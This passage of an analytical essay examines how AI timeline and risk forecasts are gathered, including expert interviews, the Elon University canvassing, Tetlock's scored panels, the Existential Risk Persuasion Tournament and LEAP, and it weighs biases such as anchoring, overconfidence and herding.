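Interviews can also show where experts' reasoning diverges. An interviewer can look for a fact that optimists and pessimists both cite and ask what each infers from it. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of Field's interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. They could settle part of this disagreement by measuring how much research speeds up when AI does more of the work but the supply of chips stays the same.

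The number of people who give a reason is weak evidence that the reason is sound. In four transcripts, participants brought up the growing length of tasks that AI can complete as a key measure of progress, and several cited METR. If METR's tasks turned out to be a poor guide to real research, all of those forecasts would be less reliable. When several experts rely on the same chart, their agreement does not give an official separate confirmation.

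### The interviewer's part in the answers

Vael Gates came closer to a random sample. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the *Interviews* website, 92 were randomly selected from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five came from recommendations. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors accepted the invitation, and thought this favoured friendly people with time to spare and people who wanted the fee.

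At some point, 73 of the 97 interviewees said that general AI would arrive eventually, but only 23 gave a date within 50 years, though others gave a very wide range. In the same year, ESPAI's respondents, who came from the same two conferences, gave HLMI even odds of arriving within about 38 years. Gates defined general AI loosely and didn't ask everyone every question in the same way, so this comparison is weak evidence of which group was more optimistic, but it does suggest that conversations are a poor way to collect dates.

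Gates also set out to inform people. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes 11 of the conversations as interviews that laid out reasons to worry about long-term risks from AI. In the wider set, the question about dates could follow a short speech on ten years of progress in deep learning and what might happen if it continued. Thirty researchers said at some point that general AI would never arrive, and nine of them also gave a date for it. When Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, 24 said yes. The proportion was probably lower in the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or annoyed. Five or six months later, about half the participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result.

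These results are good for somebody who wants researchers to think about AI risk, but they are awkward as a measurement of opinion, since an answer late in the conversation may describe what the researcher thought after hearing Gates. Pressing people does show which opinions change easily, though politeness can look the same as persuasion in a transcript. Gates compares the interviews to therapy and suspects that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects how open the conversation is, apart from the strength of the arguments. A less friendly interviewer might have gotten different answers to the same questions.

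The wording of a question can influence answers even when the interviewer isn't arguing for anything. Field's guide included a question about whether participants saw risks in automated AI research, or ways it might significantly amplify other risks. The most common concern, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify other risks. Because the question mentioned this concern, it may have prompted some of those answers, though participants may well have believed it already.

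### Interviewing people one knows

For *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts contacted researchers it knew or knew of at AI companies, safety organisations and universities. It asked them to give a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, say which evidence they found most convincing, and sum up the state of the evidence. Most of each conversation was about the evidence they found most convincing, with follow-ups about AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend or that try to gain power. AI Impacts has published summaries of individual interviews instead of overall findings.

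Everyone interviewed was already worried about AI risk and spent at least some working time trying to reduce it. AI Impacts notes that these people know the evidence well but also have an incentive to think it is strong, and it asks readers to treat the interviews as evidence for the risk claims rather than as a balanced review. A reader can use them to find the best case for worry and then look elsewhere for counterarguments. The same goes for Palisade Research's video interviews with laboratory staff.

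*Big Picture AI Safety* tried to include a variety of opinions and backgrounds, but chose its interviewees partly because they were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, but they disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Seven accepted some version of the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the slow collapse of human institutions. This disagreement is a useful finding because outsiders often assume the group agrees. Selection can't easily explain it, since a sample of people who all take the risk seriously should have produced more agreement.

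Many respondents criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from the institute was available for an interview. With only 17 participants, a whole school of thought can go unrepresented because one organisation is missing. The remedy is to recruit two or three people from that school directly, since another 50 interviews within the same network might never include one.

### Written answers about 2040

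In a written canvassing, no interviewer can steer the answers. Rainie and Anderson (2024) describe such a canvassing in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*. Elon University ran it in October and November 2023, sending the form to 2,000 people in its database of experts, more than 1,000 of them added that autumn. It encouraged them to share the link, so nobody can calculate a true response rate. In total, 328 people answered at least one question, and 166 wrote a reply to the main one, about how AI will have changed life by 2040 and what people will gain and lose. Among those who gave their main area of interest, a third were professors or teachers, 17% were research scientists, 14% were futurists or consultants, and only 9% were technology developers or administrators.

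Rainie and Anderson sorted the replies into five themes. Respondents expected that people would have to rethink what it means to be human, and that societies would have to rebuild or replace major institutions. They feared that people who rely on AI would lose skills and the habit of making their own decisions. Many worried more about companies, criminals and governments misusing AI than about AI escaping control. They also foresaw benefits, especially in medicine, education, research and business. Before the main question, respondents answered multiple-choice questions about 25 areas of life, including privacy, elections, jobs and inequality. Some of these subjects may be prominent in the essays because the form had just mentioned them.

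The multiple-choice answers on AGI split almost evenly. Forty-five percent of respondents thought it likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 49% thought it unlikely. Respondents split 48% to 46% on whether AGI could ever pose an existential risk, probably after 2040. That second result may mean little, because the essays suggest that respondents understood "existential risk" differently. Tracey Follows, who runs a futures consultancy, wrote that the real existential threat of this century is confusion over personal identity, which could destroy people from within. Other respondents probably had human extinction in mind. An interviewer would have noticed the difference and asked about it, but the form recorded both meanings as the same answer.

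### How fast the answers age

In Gates's conversations in early 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT came out, GPT-3 was an example of what AI could do. Richard Ngo told the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* that language models could solve a five-minute maths puzzle but were nowhere near writing a maths textbook. By the late summer of 2025, participants in Field's study were discussing systems that could handle software tasks of one to two hours. If the length of those tasks has doubled every four months, as Participant 1 assumed, it has grown about eightfold in the year since.

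Some reasons for a forecast go out of date faster than others. A claim about what current models can't do may be wrong within months. The startup founder's argument about investors depends on how AI companies raise money, which could stay much the same for years, and a reader can check at any time whether it still applies. Surveys collect a new date in each round but don't show which assumption failed. For Gates's interviews, 83 researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts, so anyone can check which of their arguments from 2022 later systems have disproved.

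## The case for panels whose forecasts are scored

A researcher who gave an interview in 2022 loses nothing if her arguments turn out wrong, and readers cannot easily tell which of two interviewees had better judgement if they discussed different things. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks experts should earn trust by repeatedly giving precise answers to questions that events will settle, and that they should be scored alongside generalists and members of the public. Ezra Karger, an economist who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, has helped build two large projects on this idea.

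Precision is the first requirement because vague forecasts can't be wrong. *How should policymakers use forecasting* (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026) describes a June 2026 conference at which Tetlock complained that experts retreat to phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. If an expert can decide after the event whether he meant 20% or 80%, he gets a Brier score of 0.04 whatever happens. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gets 0.25. Tetlock also thinks eminent people have little reason to give numbers, because the best they can do against unknown rivals is tie.

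### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock's views grew out of a study he began in the 1980s and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected about 28,000 forecasts from them over roughly two decades. For a typical question, the expert divided 100% among three possible futures, in which some quantity, such as a country's growth rate or defence spending, stayed about the same, went up or went down. Tetlock compared the answers with those of an imaginary forecaster who always gives each future a third, and with simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the recent trend will continue.

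The experts were only slightly more accurate than if they had given each of the three possible outcomes an equal chance, and they were less accurate than the simple rules. People forecasting in their own specialty were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. How the experts thought affected their accuracy more than their credentials did. Those who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many, and they did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. The experts whom journalists consulted most also tended to be less accurate.

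These results are a good reason not to accept a date for AGI just because a famous researcher gives it. But they concern politics, where one assassination or election can change the course of events, and some technological trends are smoother. The experts Tetlock studied also had no money at stake and got little feedback, so they might have forecast much better with practice.

He tested that possibility in tournaments that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011. Thousands of volunteers forecast world events, and some, who became known as superforecasters, stayed unusually accurate from one year to the next. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the tournament, and the others earned it on a public forecasting site. So a track record can identify forecasting skill,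 at least on questions that resolve quickly.

### Cooke's shortcut

A forecasting record takes years to build, so an official who must decide this year can't wait for one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, set out a quicker method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The organisers ask each expert the questions that matter, plus ten or so others from the same field whose answers they know and she doesn't. For every question she gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance it is above the high one. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 90% of the true answers will fall inside her ranges, split evenly above and below her middle values.

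Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would, by chance, get a pattern at least as far from this ideal. Suppose the truth falls inside Anna's range on nine of ten questions, four times on one side of her middle values and five on the other, and below it once. Her score is about 0.68. The truth falls inside Ben's range only four times, twice on each side of his middle values, and outside it six times, three at each end. His score is about 0.002. Cooke multiplies this by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, since otherwise an expert could do well with ranges too wide to be useful. Even if Ben's second score is three times Anna's, her opinion will count more than a hundred times as much as his in the combined forecast.

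In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method. Weighting by performance beat a plain average in all but one when they judged the combined forecasts on the same questions used to set the weights. The advantage was less clear on questions held back for testing, where the weighted forecasts were more informative than the plain average but less well calibrated.

The method works best when the test questions resemble the real ones. Organisers can test a nuclear engineer on valves whose failure rates they know before they ask her about a new valve. No question with a known answer resembles questions about AGI that closely. Organisers could ask AI researchers about last year's benchmark scores, but those who scored well might just be remembering the results.

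### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, concede that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to distant catastrophes, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term ones. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements.

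From June to October 2022, the institute tested this on 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They answered dozens of questions, some about the next two years and some about 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's forecasts and arguments before giving their final answers.

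The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median specialist's final forecast was a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high probabilities for one danger also tended to give high ones for the others, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general, which no fact about AI would settle.

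Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Two people who share everything they know, and who each think the other is honest and competent, should both revise their forecasts, because each has learned that a sensible person disagrees. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result could prove them embarrassingly wrong for decades. In line with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

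Some participants offer more mundane explanations. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Most of his team-mates were identified only by anonymous usernames, and many of their notes seemed hastily written. Another participant thought the argument was too complicated for written comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. If their experiences were typical, the tournament shows that this kind of discussion failed to change minds, and a week of talking in person might have worked better.

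Differences in who took part could also explain some of the gap. About 42% of the specialists had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter points out that 51% of the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The specialists who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange possibilities seriously.

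The results of the new test favoured the less worried side, because people who predicted other participants' answers well gave lower probabilities of disaster. But anyone whose opinion is near the middle of a group can predict the group well by assuming that the others agree with her. A participant with an unusual view has to work harder for the same score, even if her view is right.

### Who sits on LEAP and how it works

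The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, is in many ways a second attempt at the institute's earlier tournament. The institute dropped the teams and the debate, and it requires panelists to answer all or nearly all of the questions, whereas tournament participants could choose which to answer. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 staff of policy organisations and think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answered.

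Non-response is as serious a problem here as in ESPAI. Of the 4,013 people on the white paper's expanded lists of experts, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The other 59 experts seem to have come in by different routes, such as recommendations from people on the lists. Of those who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, against 14% of the institute's original list, and only 8% worked at leading AI companies, against 18%. To correct for this, the institute gives answers from people with ties to effective altruism roughly half the weight they would otherwise have, and answers from employees of leading companies about twice the weight. The weights hardly changed the results, but as with ESPAI, they can't correct for differences of opinion between people in the same group who joined and those who didn't.

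Each month's survey has five or six forecasting questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. Experts get about $167 for completing one, superforecasters get half as much and members of the public get $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90. The number of experts who finished a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and then by only 4%. If sceptics tire of the subject sooner than enthusiasts, losses like these could slowly shift the panel's average.

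On top of the fee, panelists can win prizes for accuracy. The institute scores probabilities with the Brier score, but many of its questions ask for a quantity, such as the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. For these, the panelist gives three values, which she thinks have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being too high. The penalty for her lowest value is 0.75 per percentage point of error if the value is too high and 0.25 if it is too low. If she gives 9%, for example, the penalty is 1.5 for an outcome of 15% and 4.5 for an outcome of 3%. Under this rule, her best strategy is to give the value she actually thinks has a 25% chance of being too high.

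Prizes can undo some of this if only the top few forecasters win. A panelist may then do better by giving bolder forecasts than she believes, because cautious ones rarely come first. The white paper acknowledges this danger. Prizes also do little to motivate panelists on distant questions, since hardly anybody will work harder in 2026 for a payment in 2040. LEAP's advantage over unpaid or flat-fee surveys is therefore mostly limited to questions that resolve soon.

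The Forecasting Research Institute prefers to settle questions with published data or independent research. Where neither exists, panelists estimate the true value on the day the question falls due. For some questions, the institute plans only to compare panelists' answers with one another. It sets the conditions for settling each question in advance, which prevents arguments later but can produce odd results. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that two days after that survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, though a newspaper reader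 might well think that what the panel had forecast had happened.

Even carefully drafted questions sometimes cause problems. The institute discarded one about AI in school lessons because panelists had read it in opposite ways, and it later corrected its description of the results of another about the speed of AI progress.

### LEAP's answers about 2040

In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast how much AI will have changed society by the end of 2040. They used a scale that the writer Nate Silver modeled on the one for earthquakes. Level 5 includes a leading brand of windscreen wiper. Level 7 is for technologies of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for technologies of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 for technologies of a millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for the rise of humans.

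Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity (level 8 or higher) and a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture (level 9 or higher). Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Because panelists had seen the same background material, this agreement is weaker confirmation than if the two groups had worked separately.

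The institute had put this question to the panel nine months earlier, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. But while 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one, 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some had surely reconsidered, and others may have answered a vague question differently on a different day. The scale is also roughly logarithmic, and nobody can measure where a technology belongs on it, so we can tell from a rise of 0.2 that opinion moved upwards, but not how much anyone's picture of 2040 changed.

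The panel gave a more definite answer to the AGI question, which its own later verdict will settle. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, by LEAP's main definition, will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%.

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall, roughly |
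|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures the chance of AGI by 2039 is about one in five, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

The multiplication is only approximate because the two medians may come from different people. For example, three experts might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2039, if it arrives before 2100, at 10%, 60% and 25%. The medians are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives a 9.5%, 48% and 12.5% chance of AGI by 2039, with a median of 12.5%. If the first and third experts swapped their second answers, this median would rise to about 24%, while the medians of the two original answers would stay the same. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking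 the median.

LEAP's result is also hard to reconcile with ESPAI's. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so AGI should be easier to reach than HLMI, yet LEAP's even-odds date is about 15 years later than ESPAI's 2042. The white paper found few differences between LEAP's four kinds of experts, so the gap probably doesn't come mainly from the economists and policy staff, who carry half the weight in LEAP and are missing from ESPAI. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel recognise it, which could add some years. The rest of the gap must come from how the two projects word their questions and combine the answers, or from which researchers replied.

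Two later waves covered risks and benefits. In the ninth, experts estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe by 2050 on the scale used in the 2022 tournament. The median was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of the tenth wave, which closed on 7 July 2026. Panelists expected average life satisfaction around the world to be about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 in 2040 at almost any speed of AI progress, barely above 5.44 in 2025.

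Conditional forecasts like these can help a government prepare for several futures, but they are hard to score. If progress is slow, nobody will learn how good the forecasts for rapid progress were. The gap between 1% and 5% also can't be attributed to faster AI alone, because a world with rapid progress would probably also have more investment and perhaps looser rules, and panelists may have taken those into account.

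### Whether a short record says anything about 2040

Tetlock's critics can accept that superforecasters are skilled and still point out that they have shown this skill mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier study fell towards chance about five years out. The year 2040 is nearly three times as far away. Over a few months, a careful forecaster can do well by finding out how often similar things have happened and adjusting slightly for the news. This method may help much less with an event that has never happened, because forecasters have to decide what counts as similar, and the two sides in the debate about AI disagree on that.

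Scoring also can't distinguish between forecasters who make the same short-term predictions. One commenter on the 2022 tournament quotes its report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least worried about AI. If a worried and an unworried forecaster both give an event in 2024 a 60% chance, they get the same score whether or not it happens, so that score gives no reason to trust one over the other about 2100. The institute has since looked for short-term questions on which the two groups disagree, including in a project that paired worried forecasters with sceptical ones.

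The white paper reports that a later analysis of the tournament found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term beliefs. Short-term skill may still carry over to distant questions, since nobody knows those answers yet. But an official who listened only to the most accurate participants would have heard much the same range of opinion as from the full panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

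LEAP's public panel shows a similar pattern. The institute had earlier scores for 832 panelists on 24 questions, on topics such as the national temperature ranking for a month or the closing price of Meta's shares. It compared the AI forecasts of the more accurate half with those of the less accurate half. The two halves showed no statistically significant difference on 50% of the 68 forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%.

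LEAP should eventually provide a better test, because all its questions are about AI and some resolve in 2027 and 2030. But it will supply fewer independent results than it has questions. If AI progresses quickly, investment, electricity use and benchmark scores will probably all be high, and everyone who guessed the general speed correctly will look skilled on all of them. When the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. With 60 questions, about a year's worth, and a correlation of 0.2, that is equivalent to fewer than five independent questions.

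The AGI forecast has its own problem because it depends on a panel still existing to judge whether AGI has arrived. When LEAP began, the institute committed to at least three years of surveys. If the panel closes in 2028 and AGI arrives in 2045, there may be no panelists to confirm it.

The institute can find out much sooner how quickly skill fades. It has asked the same kind of question about several dates, so by the end of 2030 it should know whether the people who were most accurate about 2027 were also the most accurate about 2030. If their advantage has vanished after three years, there will be little reason to trust it over fourteen. If it is as large as before, Tetlock and Karger will have the first real evidence that a record on AI questions predicts accuracy beyond a year or two.

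## The case that expert dates reflect bias more than knowledge

Scoring can pick out the best forecasters only if some people are good at the task. A thorough sceptic doubts that anyone is good at predicting AI's arrival decades ahead. She thinks a researcher who answers "2042" mostly reveals his habits of mind and his profession's interests. If she is right, surveying more researchers will only measure their shared bias more precisely.

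### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying skilled firefighters and nurses. When the two psychologists compared their views in 2009, they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* concludes that experts develop trustworthy intuitions only when there are reliable signs of what will happen and they have long practice with quick, clear feedback.

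Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. A baby developing an infection shows subtle signs, and the nurse soon learns from a blood test whether she read them correctly. A trader who picks individual shares gets plenty of feedback but has no reliable signs to learn from, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

A researcher who predicts in 2026 that HLMI will arrive in 2042 has to wait 16 years for feedback. That feedback will come only once, when skill at predicting HLMI's arrival is no longer useful.

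It is harder to say whether reliable signs exist. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasts fail because the events are unpredictable, even for clever forecasters. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Some technological trends are much steadier. For example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled at regular intervals for decades. But to turn a trend into a date for HLMI, a forecaster has to know how far the trend must continue before machines can do everything people do, and nobody has had practice at judging that.

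Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that how well experts perform depends largely on the task. He found that livestock judges, test pilots and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, condense this research into ten contrasts. The last column here applies them to predictions that HLMI will arrive in the 2040s.

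| Helps experts | Hinders experts | Dating HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Static conditions | Changing conditions | Changing |
| Judging things | Judging behaviour | Some of each |
| Agreement on what they are judging | Disagreement | Disagreement |
| More predictable problem | Less predictable problem | Less predictable |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Some errors expected |
| Repeated task | Unique task | Unique |
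| Feedback | No feedback | None until it arrives |
| Objective analysis | Subjective analysis only | Mostly subjective |
| Problem splits into parts | Problem doesn't split | Splits partly |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | A few trend models |

The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala found for AI forecasters is that everyone expects them to make some errors. They add that forecasters can do better by splitting the problem into parts and testing their judgement on those, but that surprisingly few had done so.

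AI researchers may lack skill at predicting when HLMI will arrive and still be experts at other parts of their work. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning that they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. An AI researcher finds out within days or weeks whether a change to a training method worked, so she may become very good at choosing her next experiment. That gives her no practice at predicting when HLMI will arrive, but it can make her feel qualified to do it, and people who trust her technical work can't easily tell where her skill stops.

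Her skill might carry over if progress depends only on what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", lots of hard work and money. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take. If HLMI also needs new ideas, she is more like a mathematician guessing when someone will prove a famous conjecture, which mathematicians seldom do.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also examined past predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature, on behalf of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 95 of them gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer if the source reported a group. This took some judgement.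 AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the two phrases probably mean much the same thing.

Two experts' dates often differed by 50 years. But 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing. One explanation they discuss is that predicting AI in about 20 years makes a researcher's work seem important, and the prediction is unlikely to be proved wrong during his career.

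Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data contained no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority rather than on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. An AI researcher who gave a model could therefore count as a non-expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil was counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Their paper's best-known finding is therefore not evidence either way about whether experts know more than other people.

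Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's actual background and counted those that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for people working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. These groups are small. The cleaned data contain only 13 predictions by AGI researchers, so 54% is about seven predictions.

Some predictions would fall between 10 and 25 years even if nobody favoured that range. Suppose predictors spread their answers from 5 to 100 years on a proportional scale, so that 10 to 20 years is as common as 20 to 40. The share between 10 and 25 years would be ln(25/10) / ln(100/5), or 31%. By that standard, the ordinary AI researchers show no cluster. The AGI researchers do show one, but people who sincerely think AGI is 20 years away have a good reason to work on it.

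Better evidence for the sceptic is that the predicted wait for AI changed little over the decades. If researchers had been closing in on a real date, later predictions should have put AI fewer years away. In AI Impacts' cleaned version of the data, which has 65 predictions, the correlation between the year a prediction was made and the predicted number of years until AI was slightly positive, at 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so the data could easily miss a gradual change.

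Surveys fit the idea of a permanent 20-year wait less well. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a median of 50 years in a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, although he apparently offered no options between 20 and 50. The wait for HLMI predicted in ESPAI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. A fixed habit of predicting 20 years can't explain that fall, but 18 years is within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions cluster. If researchers have now settled into the habit, a survey in 2030 should give a date near 2048.

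### Overconfidence

According to Kahneman and Klein, people tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. A researcher who hears one optimistic argument from five colleagues may feel much surer than if she had heard it once, although the other four told her nothing new. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) found general overconfidence in its case studies.

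Disagreement between experts can reveal overconfidence before the outcome is known. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between people and about half to each person's own uncertainty. If each half is V, a typical expert expects her central estimate to have a squared error of about V. But the
panelists' central estimates differ from the panel's average by a mean square of V, so if that average misses the truth by b, their mean squared error is V + b². The experts as a group are therefore overconfident unless the panel's average is exactly right.

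Experts' overconfidence is a reason to widen their ranges but not to move the middle, and wider ranges don't always support scepticism about early AGI. Suppose an expert's forecast for the arrival of AGI is a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 12 years. This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2040. If she doubles the standard deviation to correct for overconfidence, that chance rises to 34%. An official who thinks the expert is overconfident should therefore prepare more seriously for AGI by 2040.

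### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, some people are asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others are asked the same question about $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, their answers can be expected to differ by as much as half the gap between the two figures, or $35,000. The high figure makes people think of Mercedes and the low one makes them think of Volkswagens, but they confidently deny that the figure influenced them.

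A survey of AI researchers could have the same effect. Asking first about 2035 may remind them of recent successes, while asking first about 2075 may remind them of unsolved problems. If dates behaved like car prices, the 40-year gap could move answers by up to 20 years. That figure is only a guess, because the evidence on anchoring comes from laboratories, courtrooms and property deals.

Kahneman and Klein hold that errors like anchoring arise only where people lack skill. Survey organisers could test for this by randomly showing respondents either 2035 or 2075 before they answer. A large difference between the two groups' answers would be good evidence that respondents had little other basis for their dates. If the answers barely differed, that would show respondents held firm opinions, which could still be wrong.

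### The Maes–Garreau law

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people expect exciting technologies to arrive just before they die. He named this the Maes–Garreau law after Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher, and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. She found that the dates matched the predictors' seventieth birthdays, but nobody kept her data. The proposed explanation is wishful thinking, since an uploaded mind might escape death.

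Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the AI predictions they collected. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About that many would do so by chance if the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over 50 years. AI Impacts tested the law by comparing people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people date AI to the end of their own lives, a 60-year-old should expect it much sooner than a 30-year-old, but the correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

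The law doesn't hold for predicted dates of human-level AI, which is some evidence that wishful thinking isn't a major influence on them. It might still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which could save the predictor's life in a way that human-level AI by itself would not.

### Herding

A forecaster who makes the same mistake as everyone else rarely loses her reputation over it, so she may move her answer closer to what she thinks her colleagues believe. A survey would then count one opinion many times, and the resulting dates could be too early or too late. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to guess how likely their peers thought digital minds were by 2040. It raises the possibility that social or professional pressure stops some people from voicing early dates, which would make such views seem rarer than they are.

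*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) offers the closest thing to a test of herding, on the question of when an AI system with subjective experience will exist. The median AI researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034. When about 270 researchers guessed their group's median, the typical guess was 50%. If researchers were copying the supposed consensus, their own answers should have been much closer to 50%, so this is evidence against strong herding, at least on that question. The wrong guesses also show a danger of herding, because anyone who did defer to colleagues would have adopted a view those colleagues didn't hold. When researchers were asked for a year instead, the typical guess of the group's median was exactly right, at 2050.

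### Careers and money

A company that needs investors gains if people think AGI is near, and so does a charity that raises money to prevent an AI disaster. But a company that wants to avoid regulation might prefer people to think dangerous systems are far off, and academics may play AGI down to protect their reputations.

If people exaggerate to get attention, they should do so more in public than in an anonymous questionnaire. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half the surveys gave dates later than the public statements, by roughly a decade, and the rest gave similar dates. The gap could mean that researchers make bolder claims in public, or that those with bolder views are more likely to speak up. Either way, an official would do better to rely on the surveys.

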